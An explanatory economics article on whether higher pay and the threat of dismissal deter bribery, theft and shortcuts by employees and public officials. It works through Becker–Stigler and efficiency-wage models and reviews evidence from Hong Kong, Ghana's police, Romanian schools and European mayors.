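# Whether high pay and the threat of dismissal deter misconduct by employees

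## How pay and the threat of dismissal could deter misconduct

In theory, good pay deters misconduct by giving employees more to lose if they are dismissed. Someone who earns more than any other employer would pay has a reason to keep the job, and so to refuse a bribe, avoid stealing from the till or carry out a tedious safety check. Economists apply the theory to police officers, tax inspectors and other public officials, and to staff in private firms whose work the employer cannot watch all the time.

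*Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) traces the practice of raising pay to deter misconduct to the 1070s, when the Chinese chief minister Wang Anshi raised officials' salaries to stop them embezzling state funds. *An Income-Satiation Model of Efficiency Wages* (Rasmusen, 1992) quotes Adam Smith, who attributed the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers to the precious materials they handled. The modern argument dates from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which concerned police officers, auditors and other enforcers open to bribery.

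Misconduct is a deliberate breach of an organisation's rules, or of the law, by someone who works for it. Some misconduct brings in illicit income, which is money an employee gets through their job by bribery, theft or fraud. Other misconduct saves time, effort or money, as when an employee takes an unsafe shortcut by skipping or weakening a required safety step. Concealment means hiding a breach, a mistake or a danger from people entitled to know about it.

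For an employee who thinks only of income, four quantities matter:

- Pay, written w, is what the present job brings in over a year.
- The outside option, v, is the best income the employee could expect after losing the present job. The yearly difference, w − v, is the job premium. An employer who sets pay above the market rate so that employees have a reason to keep the job pays an efficiency wage.
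- The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers a given act of misconduct and that punishment follows. Audits raise it. So do reports from colleagues, who may keep quiet if they fear retaliation, meaning punishment for reporting wrongdoing.
- The gain from misconduct, b, may be a bribe, stolen goods, or the value of the time and effort that a shortcut saves.

### The Becker–Stigler condition

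Consider an employee who works for one year and has one opportunity for misconduct. Honesty brings in w for certain. With misconduct, there is a probability p that the employer finds out, dismisses the employee and takes back the gain, which leaves the employee with v. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out, and the employee ends the year with w + b. On average, then, misconduct brings in pv + (1 − p)(w + b). An employee who cares only about average income stays honest if

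w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b).

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p)b, with the average loss from dismissal on the left and the average gain from misconduct on the right. Dividing by 1 − p gives the usual form of the condition:

b ≤ (w − v) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose that pay is 100 (in thousands of dollars a year), the outside option is 70 and the detection probability is 0.10. The job premium is then 30, and the threat of dismissal deters gains up to 30 × 0.10/0.90, or about 3.3. This ceiling is low for someone who earns 100 because misconduct goes undetected nine times out of ten. To deter a gain of 10 through pay alone, the employer needs a job premium of 90, which means a salary of 160. Raising the detection probability from 0.10 to 0.25 would have the same effect at the original salary. Whether that is cheaper than raising pay depends on the cost of audits and supervision.

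The formula holds only if the employee loses the gain when caught. If the employee keeps it, the condition becomes b ≤ p(w − v). The ceiling then falls only slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0, at a detection probability of 0.10, but it falls from 30 to 15 at a probability of 0.50. This second version suits unsafe shortcuts better than bribery, because an employer cannot take back the time an engineer saved by skipping a test.

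The penalty can also be harsher than dismissal. Bris and colleagues point out that where courts send corrupt officials to prison, the outside option drops to zero. In the example, the employee then stands to lose the full 100, and the ceiling rises to 11.1. They also cite a model by Sosa (2004) in which higher pay reduces corruption only if the penalty takes away the official's whole legal income. Higher pay does not deter misconduct if the offender would keep it after being caught.

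The level of pay therefore matters less than the gap between pay and the alternatives. *Money matters* (2020), an article in *Public Administration*, calls this the relative wage hypothesis, under which public employees weigh the size of the bribe against their wage and their prospects in other occupations. If every employer in a city raises salaries by a fifth, w and v both rise by a fifth, so the job premium also grows by only a fifth.

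### Dismissal as the loss of several years' premiums

A dismissed employee usually loses more than the rest of one year's premium. The value of the post is the future job premiums the employee would lose by dismissal, plus any pay not yet received. In a model with several years, this value replaces the single premium in the condition. If dismissal costs the employee ten years of premiums at 30 a year, the value of the post is 300, and the threat deters a single act with a gain of up to 33.3. Deterring an act with a gain of 10 required a premium of 90 in the one-year case, but now requires only 9 a year. With a premium of 30 a year, a detection probability of just over 0.03 is enough to deter that act.

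| Detection probability | Largest gain deterred when one premium of 30 is at stake | Largest gain deterred when ten such premiums are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 300 |

These figures give a premium ten years away the same value as money today, but people generally give distant income less weight. If the employee discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the ten premiums are worth about 203 and the ceiling is 22.5. The figures also assume that a dismissed employee earns 70 a year for the whole decade. An employee who finds an equally good job after two years loses only 60, and the ceiling falls to 6.7.

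The value of the post shrinks as an employee nears retirement or any other planned departure. In the example, the ceiling is 10 with three years left and falls back to 3.3 with one year left. In the version of the model that Rasmusen describes, deterrence is weakest in the last period. The employee has already earned that period's pay when the theft comes to light and has no later job to lose, so only the criminal penalty remains as a deterrent.

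Large premiums are expensive, and Becker and Stigler proposed a way to recover the money. *Corruption Lecture*, Olken's slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes it as selling the post. The employer charges a new recruit an entry fee equal to the premium, which is 90 in the one-year case with a gain of 10. Over the whole job the recruit then earns no more than the market rate, but still has the full premium to lose. In theory, the employer could cut audits almost to nothing and raise both the premium and the fee to match. Olken objects that high entry fees would tempt the state to dismiss people without cause.

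An employer could require a performance bond, a sum that the employee hands over at the start and loses for misconduct. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, note that many workers could not afford one, and that an employer holding the bond gains by falsely accusing a worker. Pay that rises with seniority is open to the same abuse, because low early wages act as a bond. Deferred pay in general also acts as a bond. Its terms cover vesting (when the employee gains full ownership of shares or other promised pay), forfeiture (the loss of promised pay not yet received) and clawback (the employer's recovery of pay already received).

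In the simplest model in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989), employers that required large bonds from employees would not need to pay wage premiums or spend money on supervision. Real firms, however, supervise heavily and seldom ask for bonds. Limits on bonds are therefore part of the case for efficiency wages, because an employer that could safely hold a large deposit from each employee would have little reason to pay above the market rate.

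### Fewer bribes, but larger ones

The Becker–Stigler condition also gives the smallest bribe worth taking, which is 3.3 for the official in the example. If the government raises the official's pay from 100 to 130, the job premium doubles to 60 and the smallest bribe worth taking doubles to 6.7. The official would still take a bribe larger than that.

Bris and colleagues follow this through for citizens who apply for permits. An applicant does not know in advance whether the official will be honest. If a share h of officials is honest, the average cost of an application is (1 − h)b, and the applicant goes ahead only if the permit is worth more than that. With the smallest acceptable bribe in place of b, the cut-off is

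X* = (1 − h)(w − v) × p/(1 − p).

Higher pay raises the cut-off, so people stop applying for permits of small value and the number of bribes falls. Some of those permits would have been useful, and a count of bribes would not include this harm from corruption.

The effect on the total amount paid in bribes is less clear. In an invented example, 100 applicants seek permits that range evenly in value from 0 to 20, and every official is corrupt. With a job premium of 30, about 83 applicants pay 3.3 each, or 278 in all. With a premium of 60, about 67 pay 6.7 each, and the total rises to 444. With a premium of 90, 50 pay 10 each, and the total peaks at 500 before falling at higher premiums. A government that counted only offences would see steady improvement even while the total paid was still rising.

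The example assumes that each official asks for the smallest bribe he or she would accept, which may not be true. An official who knows what a permit is worth to the applicant could ask for nearly that much. Higher pay would then eliminate the small bribes and leave the large ones unchanged, so both the number of bribes and the total amount paid would fall. The average bribe could therefore rise either because small bribes disappear or because each official charges more, and we would need data on individual cases to tell which.

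Theft raises a related problem because the thief chooses how much to take, but dismissal is the same penalty whatever the amount. If larger thefts are no more likely to be detected, an employee who has decided to steal has no reason to stop at a small sum. Dickens and colleagues repeat Stigler's point that a thief who faces execution for taking $10 might as well take $10,000. Employers can reduce the problem by checking large transactions more closely or by seeking prosecution in serious cases.

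### Unemployment as a threat

The Becker–Stigler condition takes the outside option as given, which is reasonable for a single employer but raises a problem for the labour market as a whole. If one firm pays above the going rate, its workers have something to lose. But other firms have the same motive to raise wages, and once they do, a dismissed worker can find an equally good job, so dismissal is no longer a threat.

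In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers either make an effort, which lowers their utility by e, or shirk, and the employer detects shirking at a rate q per year. When all firms raise pay, they hire fewer people, which creates unemployment. A dismissed worker then has to wait for another job, even though every job pays the same. The prospect of that wait deters shirking, as the job premium did in the case of the single employer. A worker makes the effort if q multiplied by the difference in lifetime value between having a job and being unemployed is at least e. This is close to the version of the Becker–Stigler condition in which the offender keeps the gain, because the gain from shirking is effort not made, which nobody can confiscate.

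Solving for the wage gives what they call the no-shirking condition. Let B stand for unemployment benefit, s for the yearly rate at which workers leave jobs for reasons other than dismissal, u for the unemployment rate and r for the interest rate. Then the wage has to satisfy

w ≥ e + B + (e/q)(s/u + r).

The first two terms compensate the worker for the effort and the benefit given up. The rest is the extra pay needed to deter misconduct. Suppose effort costs 10, the benefit is 20, the detection rate is 0.5 a year, one worker in ten leaves a job each year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. With unemployment at 10 per cent, firms have to pay 51. At 5 per cent they have to pay 71, and at 2 per cent, when a dismissed worker finds a job in about two and a half months, they have to pay 131. As unemployment approaches zero, the wage they need to pay rises without limit. Better supervision lowers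 it. At 5 per cent unemployment, doubling the detection rate cuts the wage from 71 to about 50.

The formula also implies that employers must pay more to get the same discipline when unemployment benefit is generous, staff turnover is high or interest rates are high. Generous benefit makes dismissal less painful. High turnover creates vacancies for dismissed workers to fill, and a worker who expects to leave soon anyway has less to lose. High interest rates matter because the benefit of shirking comes now and the punishment later.

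Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that all workers are alike, so in their model a new employer learns nothing about a worker's character from a dismissal, and dismissal carries no stigma. This assumption matters a good deal for skilled professions. In practice, employers do ask why an applicant left the last job. Moving costs, the search for work and the loss of skills useful to only one firm add to the penalty, so dismissal can hurt even where jobs are plentiful. Shapiro and Stiglitz thought their mechanism was most important in lower-paid, lower-skilled manual work, where employers look less at employment histories. For a well-known specialist, damage to reputation may matter more than months without pay if the next employer learns of the misconduct and minds it.

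### When tolerating misconduct costs less

High pay may deter misconduct and still cost more than it is worth. Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, compared three levels of pay for tax inspectors to find which would bring a government the most revenue after administrative costs. A reservation wage equals what the inspector could earn elsewhere, and both honest and dishonest people accept it. An efficiency wage is high enough to stop bribery. A capitulation wage is less than the inspector could earn elsewhere, so only dishonest people apply, counting on bribes to make up the difference.

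Extending the worked example shows how each might be the best choice. With an outside option of 70, a detection probability of 0.10 and a bribe of 10, the efficiency wage is 160. A dishonest applicant would accept as little as 60, because the bribe brings the total to 70. Suppose a bribe lets taxpayers evade all the tax an inspector is responsible for, and the government recovers the tax whenever it detects the offence. The table adds the inspector's pay to the average tax lost.

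| Tax per inspector | Share of honest applicants | Cost at capitulation wage (60) | Cost at reservation wage (70) | Cost at efficiency wage (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | One half | 96 | 88 | 160 |
| 40 | One in ten | 96 | 102 | 160 |
| 300 | One half | 330 | 205 | 160 |

With little tax at stake, the government does best by paying the ordinary wage, as long as enough honest inspectors apply. If hardly any applicants are honest, it saves money by paying less and accepting bribery. Paying the efficiency wage is best only when a lot of tax is at stake. However, the example keeps the bribe at 10 as the tax grows. In practice, a larger tax bill would probably lead to a larger bribe, which would raise the efficiency wage too.

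In *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, Wadho (2012) modeled a government that chooses both wages and how much to spend on audits. In his model, a capitulation wage is the better choice when audits are expensive. A larger tax base widens the range in which this wage is better, while a higher outside option narrows it.

The two models give different results for dishonest societies. According to Wadho, Besley and McLaren found that the efficiency wage raises the most revenue where dishonesty is common, but in his own model the wage plays a smaller role in such places. The results differ because Besley and McLaren assume that a corrupt inspector can extract a bribe from every taxpayer he meets, while Wadho assumes that the inspector needs a taxpayer who is willing to cheat. In Wadho's model, an inspector can make more from bribes when more taxpayers are willing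 to cheat, so it takes higher pay to make honesty worthwhile. Neither result is a general rule, and a government would need to know who starts the bribery before applying either one.

A later model by Caserta, Ferrante and Reito also allows for a government that sets the lowest possible wage and tolerates corruption. All of these models count revenue and administrative costs but leave out corruption's harm to public trust and the harm from the misconduct itself. If employees skip safety checks, for example, the resulting harm could far exceed what the employer saves on wages.

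Private employers face a similar choice. Rasmusen quotes a management consultant, Mark Lipman, who advised clients to pay well as their first measure against theft. Some replied that they would rather accept the existing rate of theft and make up the loss out of employees' pay.

### Fair treatment and the choice of applicants

Suppose that a well-paid workforce does turn out to commit less misconduct. Fear of losing the job is one explanation, but there are others.

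Employees may see good pay as fair treatment and return the favor. On this account, workers who feel well treated do not steal from their employer even when nobody would notice, while those who feel cheated take something back. What they could get elsewhere matters only to the extent that it shapes their idea of a fair wage. However, Toronto Metropolitan University describes experiments in which employees on high wages first rewarded their managers with hard work and then also acted dishonestly to benefit them. If pay affects conduct through reciprocity, higher pay could reduce theft from a firm but increase fraud on its behalf.

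The other explanation is selection, by which higher pay changes who applies. Honest people may avoid a badly paid post whose main attraction is illicit income, but apply when the salary is good. In Wadho's model, every inspector is corruptible when the job pays less than they could earn elsewhere. Once pay matches that amount, the share of corruptible inspectors falls to their share in the population. Further rises do not reduce it, because they attract honest and dishonest applicants alike. Pay above the market rate therefore improves selection only if the employer can identify the honest candidates among the additional applicants.

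Rasmusen suggests another possible deterrent, which he calls satiation: a better-paid worker has less use for extra money and so is less tempted to steal it. In his numerical example, with an outside option of 1 and a possible theft of 1, a wage of 1.15 prevents the theft, while an employer who tolerates it could pay 0.78. The employer therefore pays 0.37 more in wages to avoid a loss of 1. Satiation works even if the worker has no later job to lose. It requires that the gain be money and that at least part of the penalty be something else, such as prison or shame, so it does little to deter shortcuts that save effort.

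These explanations lead to different expectations, and some observations would help to tell them apart.

| Observation | If employees fear losing the job | If employees repay fair treatment | If pay changes who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff already in post receive an unexpected permanent rise | Misconduct falls soon | Misconduct against the employer falls soon | No change until new recruits arrive |
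| Staff receive a one-off bonus that they keep even if dismissed | No change | Misconduct against the employer falls | No change |
| Detection is almost impossible | Pay makes no difference | Pay still makes a difference | Pay still makes a difference |
| Employees know they will soon leave | Misconduct rises | Little change | Little change |
| The misconduct profits the employer | Depends on whether the employer would dismiss anyone for it | Better-paid staff do more of it | Better-paid staff do less of it |

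The one-off bonus is perhaps the cleanest of these tests for fear of dismissal, because it changes an employee's income without changing the job's future value. It does not separate fair treatment from satiation, since either could make a worker who receives a bonus steal less. A change in wages at other firms is a weaker test than it looks, because higher outside pay gives an employee less to fear from dismissal but may also make them feel underpaid, and both would increase misconduct.

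Olken lists "Selection or treatment?" among the open questions in testing Becker and Stigler's theory, where treatment means the effect of pay on people who already hold the job. Simply comparing well-paid and badly paid workforces cannot answer this question, because the two groups may differ at the same time in who applied, how they feel about their employer and how much they stand to lose.

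## Whether paying public officials more reduces corruption

Higher pay has reduced corruption among public officials in some places but not in others. In Hong Kong and in town halls across the European Union, higher pay was associated with less corruption. In Ghana, police officers took larger bribes after the government doubled their salaries. The results differ partly because the places differ and partly because of research methods, since nobody keeps a full record of bribes and governments rarely set pay at random.

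### Comparisons between countries

The simplest method is to compare corruption in countries that pay their officials well and countries that don't. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) did this for 31 countries between 1982 and 1994. Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2023), in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, report that the study found that paying officials twice the average private-sector wage went with a score 0.5 points lower on a corruption scale from 0 to 6, a small improvement for a very large pay rise. An and Kweon's (2017) comparison of 43 countries was even less encouraging. They estimated that the average country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have to multiply public pay by ten to bring corruption down to OECD levels. Bris and colleagues list Van Rijckeghem and Weder's paper among those that found no significant relationship, so reviews can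 differ in how many studies they count for and against an effect.

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues improved on this method by following the same countries over several years, which removes the effect of lasting national differences such as culture. They also compared public employees' pay with that of private employees of similar age, sex, education and location, because public employees may earn more simply by being better educated.

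Across their whole sample, higher public pay relative to the private sector went with slightly less corruption. A rise of ten percentage points in relative pay went with a drop in the corruption index of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely countries differ. They then allowed the effect to vary with inequality inside the public sector, measured as pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th. At average levels of pay and inequality, they could no longer detect any effect. Higher pay went with less corruption where the ratio was below about 5, and with more where it was above about 6. Their model implies that doubling public pay in Albania would cut its corruption score from 0.74 to 0.52 standard deviations above the average. Doubling it in Brazil, where public pay is far more unequal, would raise the score from 0.65 to 0.88.

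The paper suggests that inequality might matter because an equal percentage rise gives top officials much more money than lower-paid ones, which helps them get into the clubs and parties where they meet people who pay bribes. It also suggests that a large bonus gives a lazy employee a reason to bribe the supervisor who could withhold it. The researchers tested neither idea. The pattern weakened when they included informal jobs in the private-sector comparison and disappeared when they used a single average for each country.

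A more basic problem with comparing countries is that corruption may determine pay. A government that loses revenue to corruption may be unable to afford good salaries. A government may also keep salaries low on purpose, as in Besley and McLaren's account of the capitulation wage. Bris and colleagues cite McLeod (2008) on Indonesia under President Suharto, whose regime paid officials badly so that they would depend on corrupt income. In either case, low pay and corruption would occur together even if no official's conduct depended on pay.

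Most of these studies also rely on indices of perceived corruption, which combine the opinions of experts, businesspeople and others. These people may respond to the news as much as to the amount of bribery. A burst of prosecutions, for example, can make a country look more corrupt even as its officials become more honest. Greece's corruption score worsened during its debt crisis, although the gap between public and private pay hardly changed. Officials may have taken more bribes, or an angry public may have thought worse of them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the index.

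### Hong Kong's departments, 1974–2019

Studies of the United States have variously linked higher official pay to less corruption, to more corruption, and to no difference, even though comparisons within one country should be more reliable than comparisons between countries. Part of the problem is that conviction rates for abuse of office by elected officials vary more than tenfold between states. The number of convictions therefore reflects how vigorously prosecutors pursue cases as well as how honest officials are.

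Bris and colleagues reduced this problem by studying a single city with a single anti-corruption agency. Hong Kong set up its Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974, after a senior police officer under investigation fled to London. Their June 2025 draft covers 90 government departments over 46 years, with 41,540 complaints, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. The researchers measured pay as each department's spending on staff divided by its number of staff. They used the number of times the commission reviewed a department's procedures as a measure of how many opportunities for corruption the department's work offered.

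Cases usually took about three years to get from the first offence to court, so the researchers compared corruption with pay roughly three years earlier. A 10 per cent rise in a department's average pay was associated with 2 per cent fewer prosecutions and 10 to 18 per cent fewer convictions. The total value of bribes its staff solicited or accepted, as reported in the commission's press releases, was 4 to 5 per cent lower.

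These effects are large for a modest pay rise, but pay may not have caused them. Hong Kong adjusts civil service salaries for whole bands of staff at once, following surveys of private-sector pay. If one department's average pay grows faster than another's, it is probably because the department now employs more senior staff or fewer juniors. Its corruption may then fall because junior staff meet more members of the public who offer bribes. Bris and colleagues describe controls for each department's size and opportunities for corruption, but not for its mix of ranks.

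The difference between 2 per cent and 10 to 18 per cent is also odd. Every conviction begins as a prosecution, so if better pay deterred corruption, prosecutions and convictions should fall by similar proportions. The small number of cases may explain the mismatch. The whole government averaged only about 20 convictions a year, nearly half of them in the police, so in most departments one or two cases would change the percentage a great deal.

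When the researchers repeated the analysis for successive 15-year periods, many of the periods between the early 1990s and the late 2000s showed more corruption where pay was higher. Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, in the middle of this span. The anti-corruption laws stayed the same and the commission gained investigators, but the share of the public who thought its work effective fell by almost 20 percentage points between 1993 and 2000. Bris and colleagues infer that officials became less afraid of punishment and so had less reason to protect a good salary. This explanation fits the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the pattern, and the surveys asked members of the public rather than officials.

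### Ghana's police after the 2010 pay rise

In July 2010 Ghana's government doubled the salaries of all police officers. The police had been the worst-paid public employees in the country, and people hoped that better pay would end bribery on the roads. Other groups of officials received no comparable rise, and several protested or threatened to strike.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, measured the result using records kept by truck drivers. The drivers travelled nearly 1,000 kilometres between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. From 2006 to 2012, a US-funded trade project gave them forms on which they noted each stop, the type of official, the delay and the amount paid. The records cover 2,147 trips, with 34,869 stops in Ghana. Project staff first checked that each truck's papers were in order, so officers had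 little excuse for demanding money. The average payment was just under $1.

Customs officers stopped the same trucks on the same road but did not get the pay rise. The researchers therefore compared the change in police bribes after July 2010 with the change in customs bribes, a method known as difference-in-differences. A second comparison included officials in Burkina Faso.

Relative to customs officers, the police took 119 to 126 CFA francs more per stop (500 francs were worth about $1), an increase of 25 to 27 per cent. With Burkina Faso included, the increase was 153 francs. They also spent 1.6 minutes (19 per cent) longer arguing for money at each stop. But the share of police stops that ended without a bribe rose from 10 to 19 per cent.

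The Becker–Stigler condition might explain why fewer demands succeeded but the amounts were larger. An officer with more to lose should refuse bribes that were barely worth the risk before the pay rise. Payments of one cedi, the most common amount, did become less common, while payments of two cedis and stops without payment became more common. But the theory has two versions, depending on how officers set their prices, and neither matches all of the evidence.

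| Outcome for police, relative to customs | What happened | If officers only refused small bribes | If every officer charged the new minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stops without a bribe | Up about 5 percentage points | Up | Up |
| Average taken per stop, counting refusals as zero | Up 25–27 per cent | Down | Up or down |
| Typical bribe when a driver paid one | Up about 14 per cent | Up | At least doubled |
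| Bribes paid per trip | No clear change | Down | Down |

The average bribe per stop rose, so officers must have asked for larger bribes. If they had only refused small ones, the average would have fallen, because each refusal replaces a small sum with zero. If every officer had charged the minimum bribe, bribes should have risen far more than they did, because doubling a salary at least doubles the job premium. In the earlier example, with pay of 100 and an outside option of 70, doubling pay would raise the premium from 30 to 130 and the minimum bribe in the same proportion.

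The number of bribes per trip is a problem for both versions. Police let more trucks pass without paying, but they also stopped each truck 0.7 more times per trip, and the two changes cancelled out. The margin of error rules out a fall in the number of bribes of more than about 5 per cent. Fear of dismissal gives an officer no reason to stop more trucks. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang note that the extra stops and the extra trucks let through could both mean that officers were doing their ordinary job more diligently while also charging more.

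In the Hong Kong records, offenders in better-paid departments took smaller bribes on average, so these records do not support the idea that the minimum bribe rises with pay either. However, the departments also differed in the kind of work they did.

An officer with $1,000 to lose from dismissal would refuse a $1 bribe only if the chance of detection was above about one in a thousand. The government had raised pay without stepping up enforcement. If officers thought the risk of detection was negligible, the theory predicts that higher pay would not change their behavior. That could explain why bribery did not fall, but it could not explain an increase.

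Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang propose that the pay rise increased officers' reference income, the income they thought they should have, by more than it increased their salaries. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the rise had made police officers "more important" people. Important people need high incomes, he said, so officers asked for larger bribes. The researchers had no direct evidence of what officers expected to earn. They also considered whether relatives had demanded a share of the new salaries and whether the police promoted officers who collected more bribes, but they thought neither was likely to explain the whole increase in bribes.

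The size of the increase in bribes is uncertain. Police bribes had been rising by about 50 francs a year relative to customs bribes since 2008. When the researchers limited the data to the period from July 2009 to December 2011, they still found an increase of 119 francs, but a continuation of the earlier trend would account for about half of it. Customs bribes also fell after July 2010, which widened the gap between the two. The average bribe was under $1, so a few very large payments, such as the roughly $300 that one driver recorded, can distort it. The 14 per cent increase in the typical bribe is less sensitive to such cases and is probably a better guide. These doubts are not evidence that the policy worked. If higher pay had deterred the police, their bribes should have fallen by more than those of customs officers.

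### A pay cut in Romanian schools

If higher pay reduces corruption, pay cuts should increase it. Romania's government unexpectedly cut pay in public schools by 25 per cent, and Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2014) studied standardised exam results in about 850 schools. After the cut, the pass rate in public schools rose relative to private schools. According to Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, Borcan and colleagues attributed this to more corruption among public school teachers.

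The inference is reasonable, because a pay cut is unlikely to improve teaching. But exam results are indirect evidence of corruption, and a demoralised teacher might ignore cheating without taking any money. The cut also gave teachers less to lose if they were dismissed, left them shorter of money and probably seemed unfair to them, and each of these effects could have increased corruption.

The Romanian result does not show that a pay rise would have reduced corruption. If officials judge their pay against what they expect to earn, a cut leaves them below that level, and a rise helps only if their expectations do not rise with it. Romania's teachers and Ghana's police could then both have become more corrupt because their pay fell short of their expectations, even though the teachers' pay was cut and the police officers' pay doubled.

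### Mayors on either side of a population threshold

Many European countries set mayors' salaries by population bracket. If the threshold is 5,000 residents, a town of 5,010 pays its mayor more than a town of 4,990, although the two are otherwise much alike. Researchers can compare towns just above a threshold with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. This comes close to assigning pay at random, provided nothing else changes at the threshold.

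Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026), in *Revisiting the Link between Politicians’ Salaries and Corruption*, found 97 such thresholds in eleven EU countries and matched them with more than 2.4 million public contracts from 2006 to 2020. On average, crossing a threshold raised a mayor's pay by 15 per cent, from about €2,650 to €3,050 a month, adjusted for local prices.

The researchers had no record of bribes, so they gave each contract a risk score from 0 to 1 using six warning signs:

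- a procedure closed to open competition
- no published call for bids
- a very short time to advertise the contract
- a very short time to choose the winner
- only one bidder
- heavy spending by the authority on a few suppliers

Any of these can have an innocent cause. However, earlier research by Fazekas and others found that high scores predict overpriced contracts.

| Thresholds included | Number of thresholds | Countries | Fall in risk score | Fall in per cent |
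|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only politicians' pay changes | 25 | 6 | 0.078 | 67 |
| Up to two other policies also change | 53 | 10 | 0.051 | About 20 |
| All | 97 | 11 | 0.02 | About 5 |

At most thresholds, other things change along with pay, such as the size of the council or the grants it receives from central government. The 25 thresholds without such changes give the cleanest comparison and the largest effect, but that estimate uses contracts from only 165 municipalities, about 1 per cent of the total. The other estimates cover many more places but mix the effect of pay with that of other policies. All three rows show an effect in the same direction, but its size could be anywhere from slight to very large.

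Klasnja and colleagues also tracked municipalities over time and report a fall of 0.019 points for every 1 per cent of extra pay. The average rise of 15 per cent would then mean a fall of almost 0.29 points, several times the largest figure in the table. This result is hard to reconcile with the comparisons at the thresholds, which have the stronger design.

Further checks support a real effect of pay. The risk score fell more at thresholds with larger pay rises, and the effect was concentrated in the more corrupt regions. Final contract prices relative to the authorities' own estimates were also about 5 percentage points lower just above the thresholds.

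Romania changed several of its thresholds in 2018, which provides another check. Before the reform, towns on either side of the new thresholds had similar risk scores. Afterwards, the towns with better-paid mayors scored 0.18 points lower. Where Romania abolished a threshold, the gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.11, although both figures have wide margins of error.

Higher pay put local officials in Italy at greater risk of violence. Mayors and other members of the municipal executive there earn 28.6 per cent more once a town has over 5,000 residents. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) summarises a study of this threshold by Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín. They found that towns just above it had less corrupt procurement, but that officials there were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack between 2014 and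 2020. They attribute the attacks to criminal groups turning to violence when bribery became harder.

The attacks are indirect evidence that higher pay did make officials harder to bribe, since a criminal who can still buy a decision has little need to threaten anyone. They also show that the Becker–Stigler condition is incomplete, because it assumes a briber can only pay or go away. A threatened official has something to lose by being honest, and a higher salary does not change that. The two findings on procurement should not count as fully independent, because Italy is one of the eleven countries in the wider study and the findings may draw on some of the same towns.

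### Experiments with bribes

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets the higher pay and can see every bribe. Bris and colleagues list five experiments on pay and bribery, and in three of them higher pay reduced bribery. Armantier and Boly (2011) found that higher wages made examiners in Burkina Faso less likely to accept a bribe. Van Veldhuizen (2013) in the Netherlands and Azfar and Nelson (2007) in the United States also found less corruption when pay was higher. Abbink (2000) in Germany and Barr, Lindelow and Serneels (2009) in Ethiopia found no clear effect. The samples were small, ranging from 24 in Abbink's experiment to 247 in Armantier and Boly's.

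The results from Burkina Faso are the opposite of those from Ghana's police on the road to Burkina Faso. One likely reason is that most experiments build in the conditions of the theory, so that a participant who is caught loses both the pay and the bribe. Under those conditions, higher pay tends to reduce corruption. Officials outside the laboratory, including Ghana's police, may not face the same conditions. They may also lose a career, while participants can lose only their earnings from the experiment.

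Barr and colleagues also found that the people acting as auditors tried harder to expose well-paid officials. If real auditors do the same, a pay rise increases the detection probability as well as the job premium. Recorded corruption could then increase even as officials took fewer bribes, because auditors would uncover more cases. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues suggest this as one reason higher pay is associated with worse corruption scores where public pay is unequal.

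### Whom higher pay attracts

Higher pay could change how mayors behave or who becomes mayor, and even a sound comparison of towns does not separate these effects. Klasnja and colleagues tried to separate them in Italy and Portugal, where mayors face term limits. If pay worked through the fear of losing office, it should have less effect on mayors in their last permitted term. The results suggested instead that pay worked by changing who became mayor. Gagliarducci and Nannicini (2013) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about how mayors managed public money.

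This evidence is tentative because it covers two countries and a limited number of mayors. Mayors in their last term may also have more to lose than the test assumes, since they may still fear prosecution or hope for a seat in parliament.

Some economists worry that higher pay could also attract candidates who care more about money and less about public service, and who may be more willing to exploit the post. As in Wadho's model, the result depends on whether somebody can pick out the honest applicants. Voters may sometimes do this when more candidates stand for mayor, but a police force that hires through personal connections probably would not, however many people applied.

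### Why some pay rises worked and others did not

The size of the pay rise does not explain why the results differ. Ghana doubled police pay and bribes grew, while in Europe a rise of about 15 per cent was associated with less risky contracts.

The chance of punishment explains more about corruption than pay does. Corrupt officials in Hong Kong could expect to lose their jobs and their bribes and to go to prison. Ghana raised police pay without increasing enforcement. In India, a 1997 pay reform raised customs officials' salaries, but Mishra and colleagues found no change in the evasion of import duties. In Buenos Aires hospitals, the effect of pay also depended on how closely auditors checked purchases.

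In Ghana's tax agencies, by contrast, corruption fell after the government raised pay and tightened enforcement together (Chand and Moene 1999). Light (2014) gives a similar account of Georgia, which greatly increased police salaries as part of a wider reform of the force. Neither case shows how much the pay contributed, because stricter enforcement might have reduced corruption on its own. At most, they suggest that higher pay does no harm when officials have good reason to fear being caught.

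The European results do not fully fit this explanation, because pay had its strongest effect in the more corrupt regions, where officials presumably run less risk of punishment. This may be because those regions had more corruption to remove. Better pay may also have worked mainly by attracting different candidates, which would depend less on detection.

Some of the contrast may come from how researchers measured corruption. In Ghana, the people who paid the bribes recorded them. The Hong Kong figures cover only corruption that somebody reported, and the European figures cover only contracts that looked suspicious. If well-paid officials are better at concealment, perhaps because they have more to lose, the Hong Kong and European figures would exaggerate the benefit of higher pay.

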